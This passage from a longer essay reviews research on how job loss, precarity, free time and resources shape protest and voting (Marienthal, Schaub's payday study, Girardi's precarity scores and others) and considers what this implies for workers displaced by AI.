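Maneesh Arora, a political scientist, got a different result from two surveys of about 1,000 people each, reported in Good Authority's *How the coronavirus pandemic helped the Floyd protests* (2020). He asked about seven ways the pandemic might have hurt people financially, including losing a job. Each additional hardship was associated with a 7-point higher chance of having attended a protest, after he controlled for free time. People with more free time than before were about 14 points more likely to have attended.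 In Good Authority's *Not all of last year's Black Lives Matter protesters supported Black Lives Matter* (2021), LaGina Gause and Arora used the same surveys to predict that 9 percent of people with none of the seven hardships had attended, compared with 70 percent of people with all of them.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Arora counted hardships and Chenoweth and colleagues measured joblessness. Most of Arora's seven problems, such as losing hours or tips, missing shifts to look after children, or working while ill for lack of sick leave, happen to people who still have work. A young restaurant worker on reduced hours would score high on Arora's list and also count as working in person. The 70 percent figure deserves more caution, because only about 5 percent of respondents reported all seven problems, and anyone who rushed through the survey answering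 yes to everything would also have said yes to protesting.

Arora's finding about free time is the most direct evidence that spare hours helped turnout. About 2 percent of attendees said they went partly because they had time or lived nearby, but this understates the role of time, since people who march against police violence are unlikely to give free time as their reason. However, people who plan to protest may make time for it and then report having had more of it. *COVID, Compassion, and Altruistic Mobilization* (2025) rules out one version of the free-time explanation, that non-Black Americans joined because they had no other chance to socialize, and attributes their turnout to empathy heightened by the pandemic.

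Job loss may also have contributed to the protests even if the people who marched were not the ones who had lost jobs. Lackner, Sunde and Winter-Ebmer (2025), in *The forces behind social unrest*, found that Americans who lost jobs in the pandemic reported more stress, anger and worry, and that protests were more frequent in states and weeks with more of this distress. But they counted protests, not protesters, so they could not tell who attended.

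Unemployment during the pandemic was also unusual because many people expected their employers to call them back and because government payments replaced part of their wages. Someone whose occupation is disappearing has less reason to treat the time off as temporary.

### Free hours that are hard to use

Suppose Ruth has a seven-year-old daughter. Without a salary, she can no longer pay for after-school care, so her free time ends at three o'clock. She spends most mornings on job applications, partly because her unemployment benefits require proof that she is looking for work. No supervisor can punish her for protesting, but she now has to worry that any employer she might apply to could hold it against her, and an arrest could show up in a background check.

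Surveys do not support the expectation that jobless parents would be among the people least available to protest. Beyerlein and Hipp found that people with children aged 6 to 12 were slightly more willing to protest, particularly unmarried women, and suggested that parents have more at stake in schools and safe neighborhoods. In 2020, 55 percent of Black Lives Matter protesters had a child at home, compared with 22 percent of people who attended no protest. Some of that gap reflects age, but parents were still about 6 percentage points more likely to attend when Chenoweth and colleagues held age and other characteristics constant. Children take up parents' time but also give them reasons to care about what the government does, which may matter more.

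A man who delivers meals through an app may get his free time in twenty-minute gaps between orders, and he cannot predict on Monday when those gaps will come. If a march takes place on Saturday evening, when orders peak, he gives up his best-paid hours to attend. He might have more free time in a week than an office worker and still find it harder to commit to attending. Some sociologists expect self-employed people to be more available, because they choose their hours and have no boss to offend. The 1996 survey predates such apps, and Chenoweth and colleagues did not separate gig workers from others, so the prediction about delivery drivers remains untested.

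The concept should apply most easily to retired people, who have free days, no employer and usually a steady income. But Beyerlein and Hipp's estimate for them is the lowest in the table, below even the one for full-time workers. The model holds age constant, but retirement and old age overlap so much that the low estimate may partly reflect poor health or greater respect for authority, which Beyerlein and Hipp suggest as reasons why older people protest less. Still, a person like Marta, who lives on a dividend from AI profits, may have more in common with a pensioner than with a student, and free time does not seem to lead pensioners to protest much.

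### Time that AI might free

The hours AI frees could be distributed in very different ways. If software took over a fifth of the work of an insurer's 100 claims examiners, who each work 40 hours a week, the insurer could give all of them a four-day week at the same pay or dismiss 20 of them. Either choice would free 800 hours a week. With a four-day week, all 100 would share a free Friday and keep their colleagues and salary. If the insurer dismissed 20 examiners, all the free hours would go to people who have no wage and who may soon lose the daily structure that made their time usable.

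The 20 people who lost their jobs are more available than before by McAdam's definition. The 80 who remain are less available, because they have no more free time and annoying a manager is riskier now that they have learned the insurer can manage with fewer of them. Far more workers fear losing a job to AI than have lost one, so the added risk could affect many more people than the added time.

The timing would also differ from 2020. About two thirds of Arora's respondents had more free time during the pandemic, all in the same months, when there was little else to do. AI has so far displaced people a few at a time. This hardly matters for a Saturday march, since most office workers are free on Saturdays anyway. Extra weekday hours matter more for sustained activism, such as occupying a square for weeks or spending a summer registering voters in Mississippi. The surveys asked about marches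 and demonstrations, so they may miss the kind of protest that benefits most from the free time unemployment brings. That kind also requires the most savings, because participants still have rent to pay.

The 20 former examiners can picket the insurer's office every day, but they can't strike because they no longer work there. Only the 80 who still process claims could halt the company by stopping work, and they have less free time and more to lose.

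## Money, skills and organizations

Besides free time, the 20 dismissed examiners need money for bus fares and placards to picket the insurer's office, someone who can get a permit and talk to reporters, and a list of one another's phone numbers. Two bodies of research deal with these other needs, one on what movements require and the other on why individuals stay out of politics.

### What movements need and what jobs supply

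In the 1960s and early 1970s, the leading American theories held that social movements grew out of discontent, forming when conditions worsened and people came to share a belief about the cause. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, pointed to studies that had found little or no link between deprivation and willingness to act together. They proposed assuming that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement, and studying who gathers the money and labor to make use of it. This idea is the core of resource mobilization theory, which holds that whether movements grow or decline depends more on the money, time, skills and organizations they can gather than on the amount of discontent.

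The theory starts from a problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. If a movement wins higher pensions, pensioners who stayed at home get them too, so few people will give up time and money to campaign on their own. Organizations overcome this by making it easier to take part or by rewarding those who do. McCarthy and Zald give the example of older Americans, who needed help with medical bills in the early 1960s. They formed groups to lobby for Medicare, the public health insurance program for the elderly, only after the bill had reached Congress, when a lobbying group created by the union federation AFL-CIO brought them together.

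Applied to AI, the theory implies that anger about lost jobs would not produce a movement unless someone paid for one, but the money need not come from the people who lost their jobs. Northern white liberals gave money and labor to the civil rights movement in the South, and workers with secure jobs could do the same for displaced workers. This possibility weakens the premise that insecurity reduces people's ability to act together, as long as many people keep secure jobs. If AI displaced most of them as well, much of the remaining money would belong to the owners of AI, who would have little reason to fund their own opposition.

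McCarthy and Zald studied organizations, while the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady studied individuals. They began their civic voluntarism model by asking why people do not take part in politics. According to Wikisum's *Brady, Verba, and Schlozman*, a set of graduate students' notes, they gave three answers. Some people can't take part because they lack time, money or skills. Some don't want to because they lack interest or think it would be pointless. Others were never asked because they are outside the circles in which friends, colleagues and organizations recruit one another.

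*Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) found that time, money and civic skills had powerful effects on political participation. Civic skills here are the ability to communicate and organize, which people acquire early in life and keep developing at work, in organizations and at church.

Ruth's job at the insurance company gave her money, skills and contacts, but not time. Her salary covered membership dues and a babysitter. She chaired a weekly meeting and wrote letters to angry customers, which taught her to run a discussion and make a case in writing. The colleague at the next desk asked her to sign a petition about a bus route, and would probably have invited her to a march.

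When Ruth loses her job, her salary stops at once and the invitations dwindle as she loses touch with her colleagues, but she can still write a good letter years later. A graduate whom the insurer never hires doesn't get the chance to learn that skill there. If people learn civic skills at work, the hiring slowdown could therefore do more lasting damage to those skills than layoffs do.

Researchers disagree about whether work makes people more politically active. *Employment Status, Social Capital, and Political Participation* (Lorenzini and Giugni, 2012) reviews two studies of the question. Lisa Schur found that employed people took part more than others in every political activity except voting, and that income, civic skills and requests to take part all made a difference. But when Per Adman followed individuals over time, the apparent effect of workplace experience disappeared. People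 who speak up in meetings may be people who would speak up in politics anyway.

### Marienthal

The best-known evidence that unemployment reduces political activity comes from Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), it was a Social Democratic stronghold and a center of union organization in the 1920s, with workers' clubs, a workers' library and eager readers of left-wing newspapers. Nearly everyone depended on one textile mill, which had closed by 1930.

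For their 1933 study *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel kept a file on each of the village's 478 families. To win people's trust, their team handed out clothes, held a free medical clinic and taught classes, and some of its members helped run the local branches of rival political parties. They also collected the records of the village's clubs, library and newspapers.

| What they counted | Period | Change |
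|---|---|---|
| Loans from the workers' library | 1929–31 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main political newspaper | 1927–30 | −60% |
| Subscriptions to a lighter newspaper with the same politics | 1927–30 | −27% |
| Members of the Social Democratic Party | 1927–31 | −33% |
| Members of the German nationalist athletic club | 1927–31 | −52% |
| Members of the workers' cycling club | 1927–31 | 0% |
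| Members of the Social Democratic cremation society | 1927–31 | +19% |

People had more time to read and debate, and it cost them less. The library had abolished its borrowing fee and recently taken over another village's books. Unemployed people could buy the political newspaper for less than half the price of the lighter one, yet the political paper lost more than twice the share of subscribers that the lighter one did. The clubs had cut dues for unemployed members to almost nothing. The clubs that kept or gained members offered financial benefits. The cycling club helped with the insurance that Austrian law required, and the cremation society spared families a sudden funeral bill.

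In the terms of the civic voluntarism model, most of the people who dropped out of politics in Marienthal could have stayed but no longer wanted to. One party official who used to read the political newspaper from start to finish now flipped through it and threw it away. Only 7 of the 37 members of the Young Socialist Workers were unemployed, although hardly anyone in the village had a job. Hostility had also shifted from politics to neighbors. Anonymous reports to the authorities of people working while on relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of the later reports proved unfounded.

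Money still mattered, although the price of a newspaper did not. On average, families lived on about a quarter of normal wages. Lazarsfeld (1932) sorted the villagers by morale in a preliminary report, *An unemployed village*. The 14 percent he called unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month, the 47 percent he called resigned had 30, and the 39 percent he called broken had 23. Relief payments shrank the longer people were out of work, so he expected more villagers to break.

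The study has no comparison village, and some of its counts begin in 1927, before the mill closed. Some clubs lost members who moved away, which is the main reason the nationalists' glee club shrank by 62 percent. Turnout stayed at 92 to 94 percent, but Austrian law required people to vote, so turnout doesn't measure their interest in elections. Jahoda and colleagues also noticed that politics in Germany was growing more violent during the same slump, and they thought Marienthal might have stayed calm because everyone there had suffered the same fate.

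Marienthal was also an extreme case, because the mill had been the center of social life as well as the source of wages. Most people who lose their jobs to AI today have neighbors who still work, so the surveys of recent decades are a better guide to their situation.

### The long-term unemployed today

In 2010 Lorenzini and Giugni interviewed 95 people aged 18 to 34 in Geneva who had been out of work for at least a year, and more than 300 people in the same age group who had permanent jobs. They asked about political activity over the previous twelve months.

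| Young people in Geneva who... | Long-term unemployed | Employed |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted a politician, an official, the media or a court | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| Bought or boycotted products for political reasons | 22.1% | 37.2% |
| Protested, including by wearing a badge | 20.0% | 18.3% |
| Belonged to at least one association | 42.6% | 39.8% |
| Were less socially active than most people their age | 34.4% | 21.8% |
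| Found it difficult to live on their income | 35.8% | 8.2% |

The unemployed group had much less money and somewhat less of a social life, but it clearly lagged in only one political activity, shopping for political reasons, which takes money. The sample was small, so the true share of unemployed people who protested could be anywhere from about 7 points lower to 11 points higher than the share of employed people who did. Still, the table shows nothing like the collapse in Marienthal.

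Belonging to an association made much more difference to whether people protested than having a job. Lorenzini and Giugni estimated that unemployed members had a 27 percent chance of protesting and employed members a 31 percent chance, while non-members had an 11 percent chance whether or not they had a job. People already interested in politics may be more likely to join associations, so membership may not cause all of this gap.

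Giugni and Lorenzini's *Employment Status and Political Participation*, from the same project, found no significant difference between young unemployed and employed people in any of five kinds of activity, including voting. Among the unemployed, those who were worse off financially protested more, and those who were more socially isolated protested less. Losing a job usually brings both financial hardship and isolation, which may be one reason simple comparisons of people with and without jobs find so little difference.

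In *Between Evasion and Activism*, Hobbins and Lahusen (2015) studied how unemployment affects political participation by interviewing 37 young adults in Cologne, Germany, and Karlstad, Sweden, who had all been unemployed for at least a year. Almost all of them distrusted politicians and the employment service. Some avoided politics altogether, others only voted, and a third group also marched, blogged or argued with officials. The people around them, rather than their nationality, class or education, accounted for the difference. Magnus, who kept away from politics, could not remember his friends ever mentioning it. Hanna voted partly so that her mother would not think her ignorant. Cansu doubted that demonstrations changed anything but said she attended them "because of my friends."

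Most of these people had not lost the means to protest, and the activists were about as disillusioned as the others. The activists differed in that someone had asked them to take part, or would have noticed if they stayed away. Thirty-seven interviews cannot show how common each type is, and people partly choose friends who share their interests. But the pattern fits the Geneva survey, and it means that the effect of losing a job depends a good deal on whether a person's politically active friends were coworkers.

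### Unemployment, money and voting

Unemployment is more clearly linked to voting than to protest. *Unemployed people and those residing in rural areas*, by the EU agency Eurofound, reports that non-voting rises with the unemployment rate, and that discontented citizens are more likely to protest and less likely to vote. Dolan (2025), in *Personal crises reduce voter turnout*, describes a similar American study in which people who had lost a job, faced eviction or run into financial trouble were less likely to vote. Some of them took up other kinds of political action, especially when the crisis was itself a political issue, as the pandemic was.

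These studies cannot easily separate the effects of losing a job from those of always having been poor. Ojeda (2018) argues that the difference in participation between rich and poor consists of two gaps, one due to people's present income and the other to the income of the family they grew up in. Losing a job can create only the first. On this view, a displaced office worker from a comfortable family would remain more active than someone who had always been poor, though Ojeda's evidence for the two gaps was mixed in places.

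Schaub (2021), in *Acute Financial Hardship and Voter Turnout*, uses the varying time between paydays to isolate the effect of running out of money. Most German employers pay their staff on the last bank working day of the month, so if a month ends on a weekend, the money arrives on the Friday before. An employee paid on Friday, May 29, 2026, had to make the money last 32 days, until Tuesday, June 30. The wait for the following payday was 31 days, and in some months it is only four weeks.

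Schaub compared months when pay had to last longer, because the previous payday had come early, with all other months. The average wait between paydays was 32.1 days in the first group and 29.8 in the second. The longer waits come at irregular intervals and are unrelated to people's education, character or politics, so any difference in political behavior between the two groups of months is probably due to the shortage of money.

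Schaub used polls of more than three million people since the 1980s. Among people below the poverty line, the share who intended to vote was 1 to 5 percentage points lower in stretched months, depending on the poll, and 1.5 to 11 points lower toward the end of those months. People above the poverty line showed little or no effect. The shortage made people sadder, more restless and less confident that they could understand or influence politics. It did not reliably reduce their interest in politics or the time they spent with others.

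Schaub also examined 1,089 German elections between 1946 and 2019. Turnout was 5 percentage points lower when an election fell in the last week of a stretched month. This drop is hard to reconcile with the polls. Only about 16 percent of the electorate is poor, so turnout among the poor would have to fall by about 31 points to lower the total by 5. Even if the poorest third of voters all ran short of money, their turnout would have to fall by 15 points, more than the largest drop in any of the polls. The result rests on 238 elections, some held on the same day, and the polls probably give a better estimate of the size of the effect.

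The shortage reduced voting intentions among the working poor but not among the unemployed. Schaub suggests that unemployed people have more practice at living on very little, and the German state pays the rent of people on long-term benefits, a bill that low earners struggle to cover. If AI cuts the pay or hours of people who keep their jobs, it may discourage them from voting more than a layoff with decent benefits would.

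The 21 poor Berliners whom Schaub interviewed described other obstacles. One woman who followed politics closely stayed away from meetings because she could not afford the fare and was afraid of being caught without a ticket. A man who sometimes spoke at public forums about living in poverty dreaded invitations to lunch because he did not know who would pay. Volunteers for an anti-poverty network managed better because it arranged meetings in advance and usually covered their expenses. In the polls, belonging to a political party reduced the effect of running short of money, but belonging to a union did not, which is some evidence against the view that unions keep hard-pressed members politically active.

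### The protest gap in the Great Recession

Protest increased across Europe after the financial crisis of 2008, which might seem to show that hardship outweighs a lack of resources. The increase could have come mostly from people who were still well off, however. Rodon and Guinjoan (2018), in *Mind the Protest Gap*, tested this with surveys of more than 128,000 people in 25 European countries between 2006 and 2014. Leaving out the other characteristics they controlled for, and comparing only people with high and low incomes, their model is

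chance of protesting = *a* + *b* × high income + *c* × unemployment + *d* × high income × unemployment

where "high income" is 1 for people with high incomes and 0 for people with low ones, and "unemployment" is the country's unemployment rate. The gap between the two groups is then *b* + *d* × unemployment. If *d* is positive, the gap widens as unemployment rises, and if it is negative, the gap narrows.

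Rodon and Guinjoan found that, on average, rich and poor people were about equally likely to demonstrate. But where unemployment was high, people with high incomes were considerably more likely to demonstrate than elsewhere, and people with low incomes only slightly more. People with little education were, if anything, slightly less likely to demonstrate. Petitions and boycotts showed the opposite pattern, since poorer people took part less when unemployment was low and caught up when it was high. The increase in demonstrations therefore came disproportionately from people with money and education, while the poorest mostly turned to petitions and boycotts, which demanded less of them.

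This supports the withdrawal hypothesis, but only for demanding forms of protest. The comparison is also partly between countries. If educated people in Spain have always been more likely to march than educated people in Norway, the model would attribute some of that difference to Spain's higher unemployment. A country's unemployment rate also does not show which marchers had lost work.

A programmer displaced by AI would be highly educated but have a low income, and these would push their political participation in opposite directions. Most of the research cannot show which effect would be larger, because most people who lost their jobs in past recessions had little education.

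### Winning without organizations

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that people without money or connections have won concessions through disruption, such as riots, sit-ins and refusals to follow the rules, rather than by building organizations, and that they win most while officials are alarmed. Organizers typically respond to such an outbreak by signing up members, collecting dues and negotiating. In Piven and Cloward's view, this diverts energy from the disruption and makes the new organization dependent on officials and donors, who lose interest in it once the unrest ends.

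If they are right, displaced workers could lose their organizations without losing much influence. One of their main cases was the movement of unemployed Americans in the Great Depression, which had very few resources. From 1930, local Unemployed Councils, mostly led by Communists, marched on city halls, crowded into relief offices and carried evicted families' furniture back into their homes. In August 1931, police in Chicago killed three men at an eviction protest, and the city temporarily suspended evictions. In 1933, Congress voted 500 million dollars for relief.

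Later events also fit their theory. By 1936 the rival groups of unemployed people had merged into a national organization, the Workers' Alliance of America, which lobbied Congress and bargained with relief officials. The Alliance could not stop the federal government from replacing direct relief with public jobs that reached only a minority of the unemployed. It dissolved in 1941.

The first half fits less well, because the protesters of the early 1930s had organized support. The Communist Party supplied trained organizers, leaflets and meeting places, much as McCarthy and Zald would expect of an outside supporter. Other events could also explain when relief came and when the movement faded. Relief came after voters had voted out a president in a landslide and given the other party large majorities in both houses of Congress. The movement faded as unemployment fell from its 1933 peak and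 public jobs absorbed many potential protesters, which could have happened without the Alliance.

In a review of resource mobilization research, Jenkins (1983) agrees with Piven and Cloward that disruption leads to success and that people can disrupt without a formal organization, but rejects their claim that formal organization necessarily gets in the way. Later protests by unemployed Europeans suggest a similar middle position. Della Porta (2008) studied six countries and found that protests against unemployment usually depended on loose local alliances with unions, left-wing groups or charities. Workers facing mass dismissals mounted better-organized protests than the long-term unemployed, whose outbursts were more sporadic and disruptive. Typical tactics included occupying welfare offices, long marches and hunger strikes.

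Disruption therefore seems to require fewer resources than lobbying but still require some help from people who have them. Protesters also need a place or process they can disrupt. In the 1930s, crowds could fill a relief office until a caseworker gave in. If a welfare agency decides claims by software and has no waiting room, protesters would have to find another target.

### AI tools as a substitute

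Cheap AI tools could make up for some of what people lose with their jobs. In the 1970s, a movement that wanted press releases, leaflets in several languages or a plain summary of eviction law had to find a skilled volunteer or pay someone. A laid-off warehouse worker with a chatbot can now produce all three in an afternoon. This would most help people who never had an office job where they could learn these skills, including graduates who cannot get one.

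AI might also help people find one another, as Hadshar hopes. The several hundred applicants who never heard back from the insurer have no way of knowing who the others are. A service that matched people who had applied for the same vanished jobs could give them a list of one another's names, like the one the dismissed examiners already have.

The older evidence gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. In Marienthal, reading became free and political newspapers became cheap, yet people read less. A chatbot makes political activity easier in much the same way, but it would not by itself restore anyone's interest. The activities that did attract people there had fixed hours and were done with other people. About fifty women came to a clothing-pattern course twice a week for two months, and it was so popular that the researchers extended it. An essay competition for teenagers, which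 they could have entered alone at home, failed for lack of entries. Schaub's volunteers likewise credited meetings that someone had arranged for them, and Cansu marched because her friends did.

An AI system can send a laid-off examiner a personal invitation to a meeting, but she may find it easier to ignore than a former colleague's phone call. To test how much this matters, researchers could give one group of laid-off workers an AI assistant for organizing, pay a second group's fares to a monthly meeting with former colleagues, give a third group neither, and compare their political activity a year later. If the first group were as politically active as the second, the Marienthal comparison would be misleading.

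Writing that takes little effort may also be less useful to the people who send it. A legislator who receives 5,000 letters can infer that 5,000 people cared enough to spend an evening writing. Once software can write the letters in a minute, the legislator learns much less from them, and citizens may have to show their commitment in ways that take more effort, such as protesting in person. According to Rodon and Guinjoan, people with low incomes fall behind in that kind of protest when unemployment is high.

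A union can spend its strike fund against any employer, but a group that relies on a commercial AI model for its writing, translation and membership lists depends on the company that runs the model, which can raise the price, change the terms or close the account. This would hardly matter in a dispute with a landlord, but it would matter a great deal if the group were campaigning against the company that supplies its model, such as Hadshar's fictional Apex AI.

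## When insecurity brings people out to protest

People in insecure jobs often protest even though they tend to have less of the money, skills and organizations that make protest easier. On May 1, 2001, Italian activists drew about 5,000 people to a parade against precarious work in Milan. By 2005 the parade was attracting 120,000 people and had spread to other European countries. Delivery riders work alone and have little protection against dismissal, but British riders went on strike when Deliveroo tried to move them from an hourly wage to payment per delivery. Girardi (2024), in *Precarity and political protest*, describes these cases and adds that delivery riders found it hard to keep their campaigns going because they lacked a stable organization and the companies could easily replace them.

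The marchers and riders mostly had work, and they were angry about what was happening to it. McCarthy and Zald assumed there was enough of this anger for protest, but other researchers think it varies a good deal and depends on what people compare their lives with.

### Grievances and relative deprivation

A grievance is something people resent and think someone should put right. How aggrieved people feel does not depend only on how poor they are. A hospital cleaner who has always earned 1,500 euros a month, as her friends do, may resent her pay less than a translator resents a fall from 4,500 euros to 3,000. The translator still earns twice as much but experiences relative deprivation, the sense of having less than one had, expected or believes one deserves.

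The political scientist Ted Gurr built a theory of political violence on this idea in 1970. Paasonen (2020), in *Are the unhappy unemployed to blame for unrest*, explains that Gurr's theory depends on how people see their own situation, so they can feel deprived even if an outsider would think them comfortable. The theory predicts the most unrest when hopes rise faster than living standards, or when a period of improvement suddenly reverses.

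Early tests gave little support to the theory that hardship leads to protest. *Economic Insurance and Protest Mobilization* (McDade, 2022) cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 that found no link between mass discontent and collective violence. The theory fell out of fashion and regained attention only after the 2008 financial crisis, when hardship and protest rose together in much of Europe.

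### Being badly off and becoming worse off

*Economic Grievances and Political Protest* (Kurer, Häusermann and colleagues, 2018) probably best explains why studies of hardship and protest contradict one another. Some studies compare people with the rest of society, and others compare them with their own past. A low-paid cleaner is worse off on the first comparison, and a translator whose income has fallen is worse off on the second. Calling both "hardship" mixes two conditions that may have opposite effects on protest.

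To separate them, Kurer and colleagues combined the European Social Survey, which interviews people across the continent about their politics and circumstances, with EU data on household incomes and living conditions from 2006 to 2012. They looked at three activities: demonstrating, boycotting products and signing petitions. People at a lasting economic disadvantage were less active, while people whose economic prospects had worsened were more active. Leaving out the other influences, the finding has the form

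political activity = *a* − *b* × disadvantage + *c* × worsening

where *b* and *c* are both positive. A study that compares rich and poor people in a quiet year will mostly detect *b* and conclude that hardship silences people. A study that compares a country before and after a crash will mostly detect *c* and conclude that hardship rouses them.

A layoff affects both worsening and disadvantage, but probably not at the same time. In the first months, a dismissed office worker's situation has become much worse, but savings and benefits keep her disadvantage small. Three years later, if she is still out of work, her income is low but has stopped falling. The same job loss could therefore push her toward protest at first and away from it later. This is inferred from comparisons between different people, since the survey uses new respondents each time.

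The measures of hardship have a related weakness. The income data and the political survey come from different people, so researchers can link them only through characteristics that both record. If a translator loses her biggest client while other translators are doing well, this measure will miss her loss. It does have an advantage over asking people whether they feel deprived, because it doesn't depend on their mood. Angry people may be more likely both to march and to describe their finances bleakly.

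### Protest nearby

Kurer and colleagues also collected data on how much organized, visible protest took place in 28 European countries. Where there was a lot of it, people at a lasting disadvantage were no longer less active than others. The researchers favor the explanation that people need a signal that others are acting. A poor person who sees a protest in the next street learns that their complaint is widely shared, and can join without having to organize anything.

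I would be cautious about applying this to the hardest kinds of protest. Some of the activity that Kurer and colleagues found among disadvantaged people may have been signing petitions, which takes a minute, rather than marching. That would match Rodon and Guinjoan's findings. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a country where poor people are more willing to protest will have more visible protest.

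Older evidence points in the same direction, however. *Lower Class Insurgency and the Political Process* (1992), a study of American newspaper reports from 1890 to 1940, found that a change in the political environment was key to the extensive protests by the unemployed. Whether unemployed people protest seems to depend on the political environment as well as on how badly off they are.

Visible protest is common at present. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker* counted more than 113 significant antigovernment protests in over 69 countries in the year to February 2026. According to the European Democracy Hub's *The 2025 Surge in Global Protests Is Continuing in 2026* (2026), young people were the main force behind the protests in Serbia and Slovakia. Most of these protests were not about work, but the subject may not matter much if the signal is simply that people like you are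 in the streets.

Kurer and colleagues built on a 2016 study by Maria Grasso and Marco Giugni, who found that people who felt worse off than before the crisis were more likely to have protested. The size of this effect depended on the economic and political conditions in their country. Grasso and Giugni argue that generous social spending encourages people to see their troubles as a shared problem that the government should solve.

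The effect of a sudden worsening on protest also depends on the emotion people feel. Galais and Lorenzini (2017) found that during the crisis in Spain, grievances about unemployment, and a decline in their finances or working conditions, led people to demonstrate. Anger strengthened the effect of grievances on protest, while anxiety weakened some of it. A worker who learns that an AI system may replace her could easily feel more anxious than angry, though this would depend partly on whom she blames.

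Protest driven by insecurity may also fade quickly. In *Fierce but short-lived*, Hooghe (2015) argues that sudden grievances can overcome the usual pattern in which people with more resources participate more, but only when the grievances are highly unusual. Even then, he argues, they will probably not sustain participation for long. If so, displaced workers are less likely to check concentrated power over many years.

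### Insecure but not poor

Girardi's study separates precarity from economic hardship, which most studies treat as one thing. It is about people in the position Ruth was in last June, when the insurance company put her on a six-month contract at full pay.

Researchers have usually measured precarity by the contract a person holds. Girardi thinks this no longer works, because a permanent contract protects some people far better than others. A cook in a small restaurant and an engineer at a state railway may both have one, but the cook is much more likely to be looking for work next year. Girardi therefore estimated each person's risk in three steps:

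1. Using the EU's Labour Force Survey for 2016, Girardi counted people as precarious if they were unemployed, out of work against their will, or in temporary, part-time or similar work they had not chosen. People in permanent jobs counted as not precarious.
2. For each country, a statistical model estimated how the chance of being precarious varied with age, gender, education, migrant status, occupation, sector and size of workplace.
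3. Girardi applied these estimates to people in 13 Western European countries whom the European Social Survey had interviewed in 2016 and 2017.

Each respondent received a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.4 for a waiter means that people with the same characteristics in the same country are precarious 40 percent of the time. The scores predicted real insecurity fairly well. A person with an average score had about a 25 percent chance of being unemployed or on a temporary contract, compared with 37 percent for a person whose score was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average).

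Girardi then examined how people's scores related to voting and to joining a lawful demonstration in the previous 12 months, holding constant their education, interest in politics, hardship and other characteristics. The analysis of protest covered 15,902 people.

| Activity | Coefficient for precarity | Standard error | Odds at a score of 1, relative to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | −0.301 | 0.179 | 0.74 |
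| Protesting | 0.616 | 0.210 | 1.85 |

The last column is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the coefficient. Girardi describes the protest result as an 84 percent rise in probability, but coefficients of this kind give changes in odds. For someone with a 10 percent chance of protesting, the odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 1.85 gives a chance of about 17 percent. The same calculation lowers an 80 percent chance of voting to about 75 percent. The voting result is weak, since chance would produce an estimate that large almost one time in ten if precarity made no difference.

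Almost nobody moves from a precarity score of 0 to a score of 1. Girardi's figures imply that one standard deviation is about 0.15, and a difference of that size raises a 10 percent chance of protesting to about 11 percent. Precarity seems to go with more protest, but ordinary workers differ little in how likely they are to protest because of it.

The effect also depends on money. When Girardi let it vary with economic hardship, the coefficient for precarity became

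1.560 − 0.464 × hardship

Hardship here is a four-point scale based on how people feel about their household income. Scoring it from 1 to 4 fits the other results, because the formula then gives the average effect of 0.616 at a hardship of about 2, where one would expect a typical Western European to be.

| How people manage on their income | Hardship | Coefficient for precarity | Odds of protesting at a score of 1, relative to 0 |
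|---|---|---|---|
| Living comfortably | 1 | 1.096 | 3.0 |
| Coping | 2 | 0.632 | 1.9 |
| Finding it difficult | 3 | 0.168 | 1.2 |
| Finding it very difficult | 4 | −0.296 | 0.7 |

The coefficient reaches zero at a hardship of about 3.4. Girardi found a clear effect of precarity only among financially secure people, so the negative value in the bottom row should not count as evidence that insecurity keeps the very poor from protesting. It is safer to conclude that insecurity mobilizes people who can still pay their bills and makes little or no difference to people who can't.

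In the same model, the effect of hardship is 0.181 − 0.464 × precarity, which is positive for anyone with a precarity score below about 0.39. Among people in fairly safe jobs, those who struggled with money therefore protested more than those who did not. Either problem by itself went with more protest, and having both added little. This fits less well with the rest of the literature and contradicts the finding by Kurer and colleagues that disadvantage demobilizes people, possibly because Girardi used people's own view of their finances, which may capture resentment as well as a lack of money.

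Girardi expected precarity to mobilize people more in countries with generous unemployment benefits, partly because benefits give them time and energy for politics. But the length of benefits, the share of the wage they replaced, the number of people they covered and the generosity of the wider welfare state made no difference. Girardi suggests that benefits may increase people's means to mobilize while reducing their grievances.

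In the remaining country comparison, precarity made less difference to whether people protested where insecurity was common. This also went against expectations, as Girardi thought that people there would be more likely to blame the government and would therefore protest more. In this model, the coefficient on a person's precarity score is 0.25 − 0.68 × the country's average score, expressed as a change in the probability of protesting. Where the average is 0.2, a person with a score of 0.5 is about 4.6 percentage points more likely to protest than a person with a score of 0.1. Where the average is 0.3, the difference is about 1.8 points.

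In countries where precarity was common, both secure and insecure people protested more, and the gap between them was smaller. That could encourage anyone who hopes AI-related insecurity would unite workers. But the comparison covers only 13 countries, and in some of them insecure labor markets and a long habit of demonstrating may have largely separate causes.

Girardi's score is also limited for thinking about AI because it depends on a person's age, education, occupation and workplace, none of which changed when Ruth's company began testing software that reads claims. Her score would have been the same in January, when she had a permanent job, and in June, when she did not. The results therefore apply more to people in usually insecure jobs, such as catering, cleaning or the arts, than to people whose safe jobs have suddenly become unsafe. Girardi also did not control for left-right views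 or union membership, so some of the association could exist because insecure fields attract or produce people who like to protest.

### Fear of losing a job

An analysis of about 35,900 people in 18 countries measures something closer to what Ruth felt in January. It also uses the European Social Survey, from 2008–2010 and 2016–2018, and leaves out retired and permanently disabled people. Interviewers asked respondents how likely they were to be unemployed and looking for work for at least four weeks in the coming year. Of those who thought it likely, 77.5 percent had a job at the time.

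Among people who expected to lose their job or stay out of work, 9.3 percent had demonstrated in the past year, compared with 7.9 percent of others. With other characteristics held constant, the odds of having demonstrated were 27 percent higher for people who thought unemployment very likely than for those who thought it not at all likely. That would raise an 8 percent chance to about 10 percent. Fear of future unemployment mattered more than low income, money troubles or past unemployment, none of which had a significant effect.

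Insecurity mattered much less than union membership, education or country. Union members had 69 percent higher odds of protesting than non-members, and each step up a five-point education scale raised the odds by 22 percent. The share of people who demonstrated ranged from 2 percent in Slovenia to 17 percent in Spain, and Slovenians who felt insecure were far less likely to demonstrate than Spaniards who felt secure.

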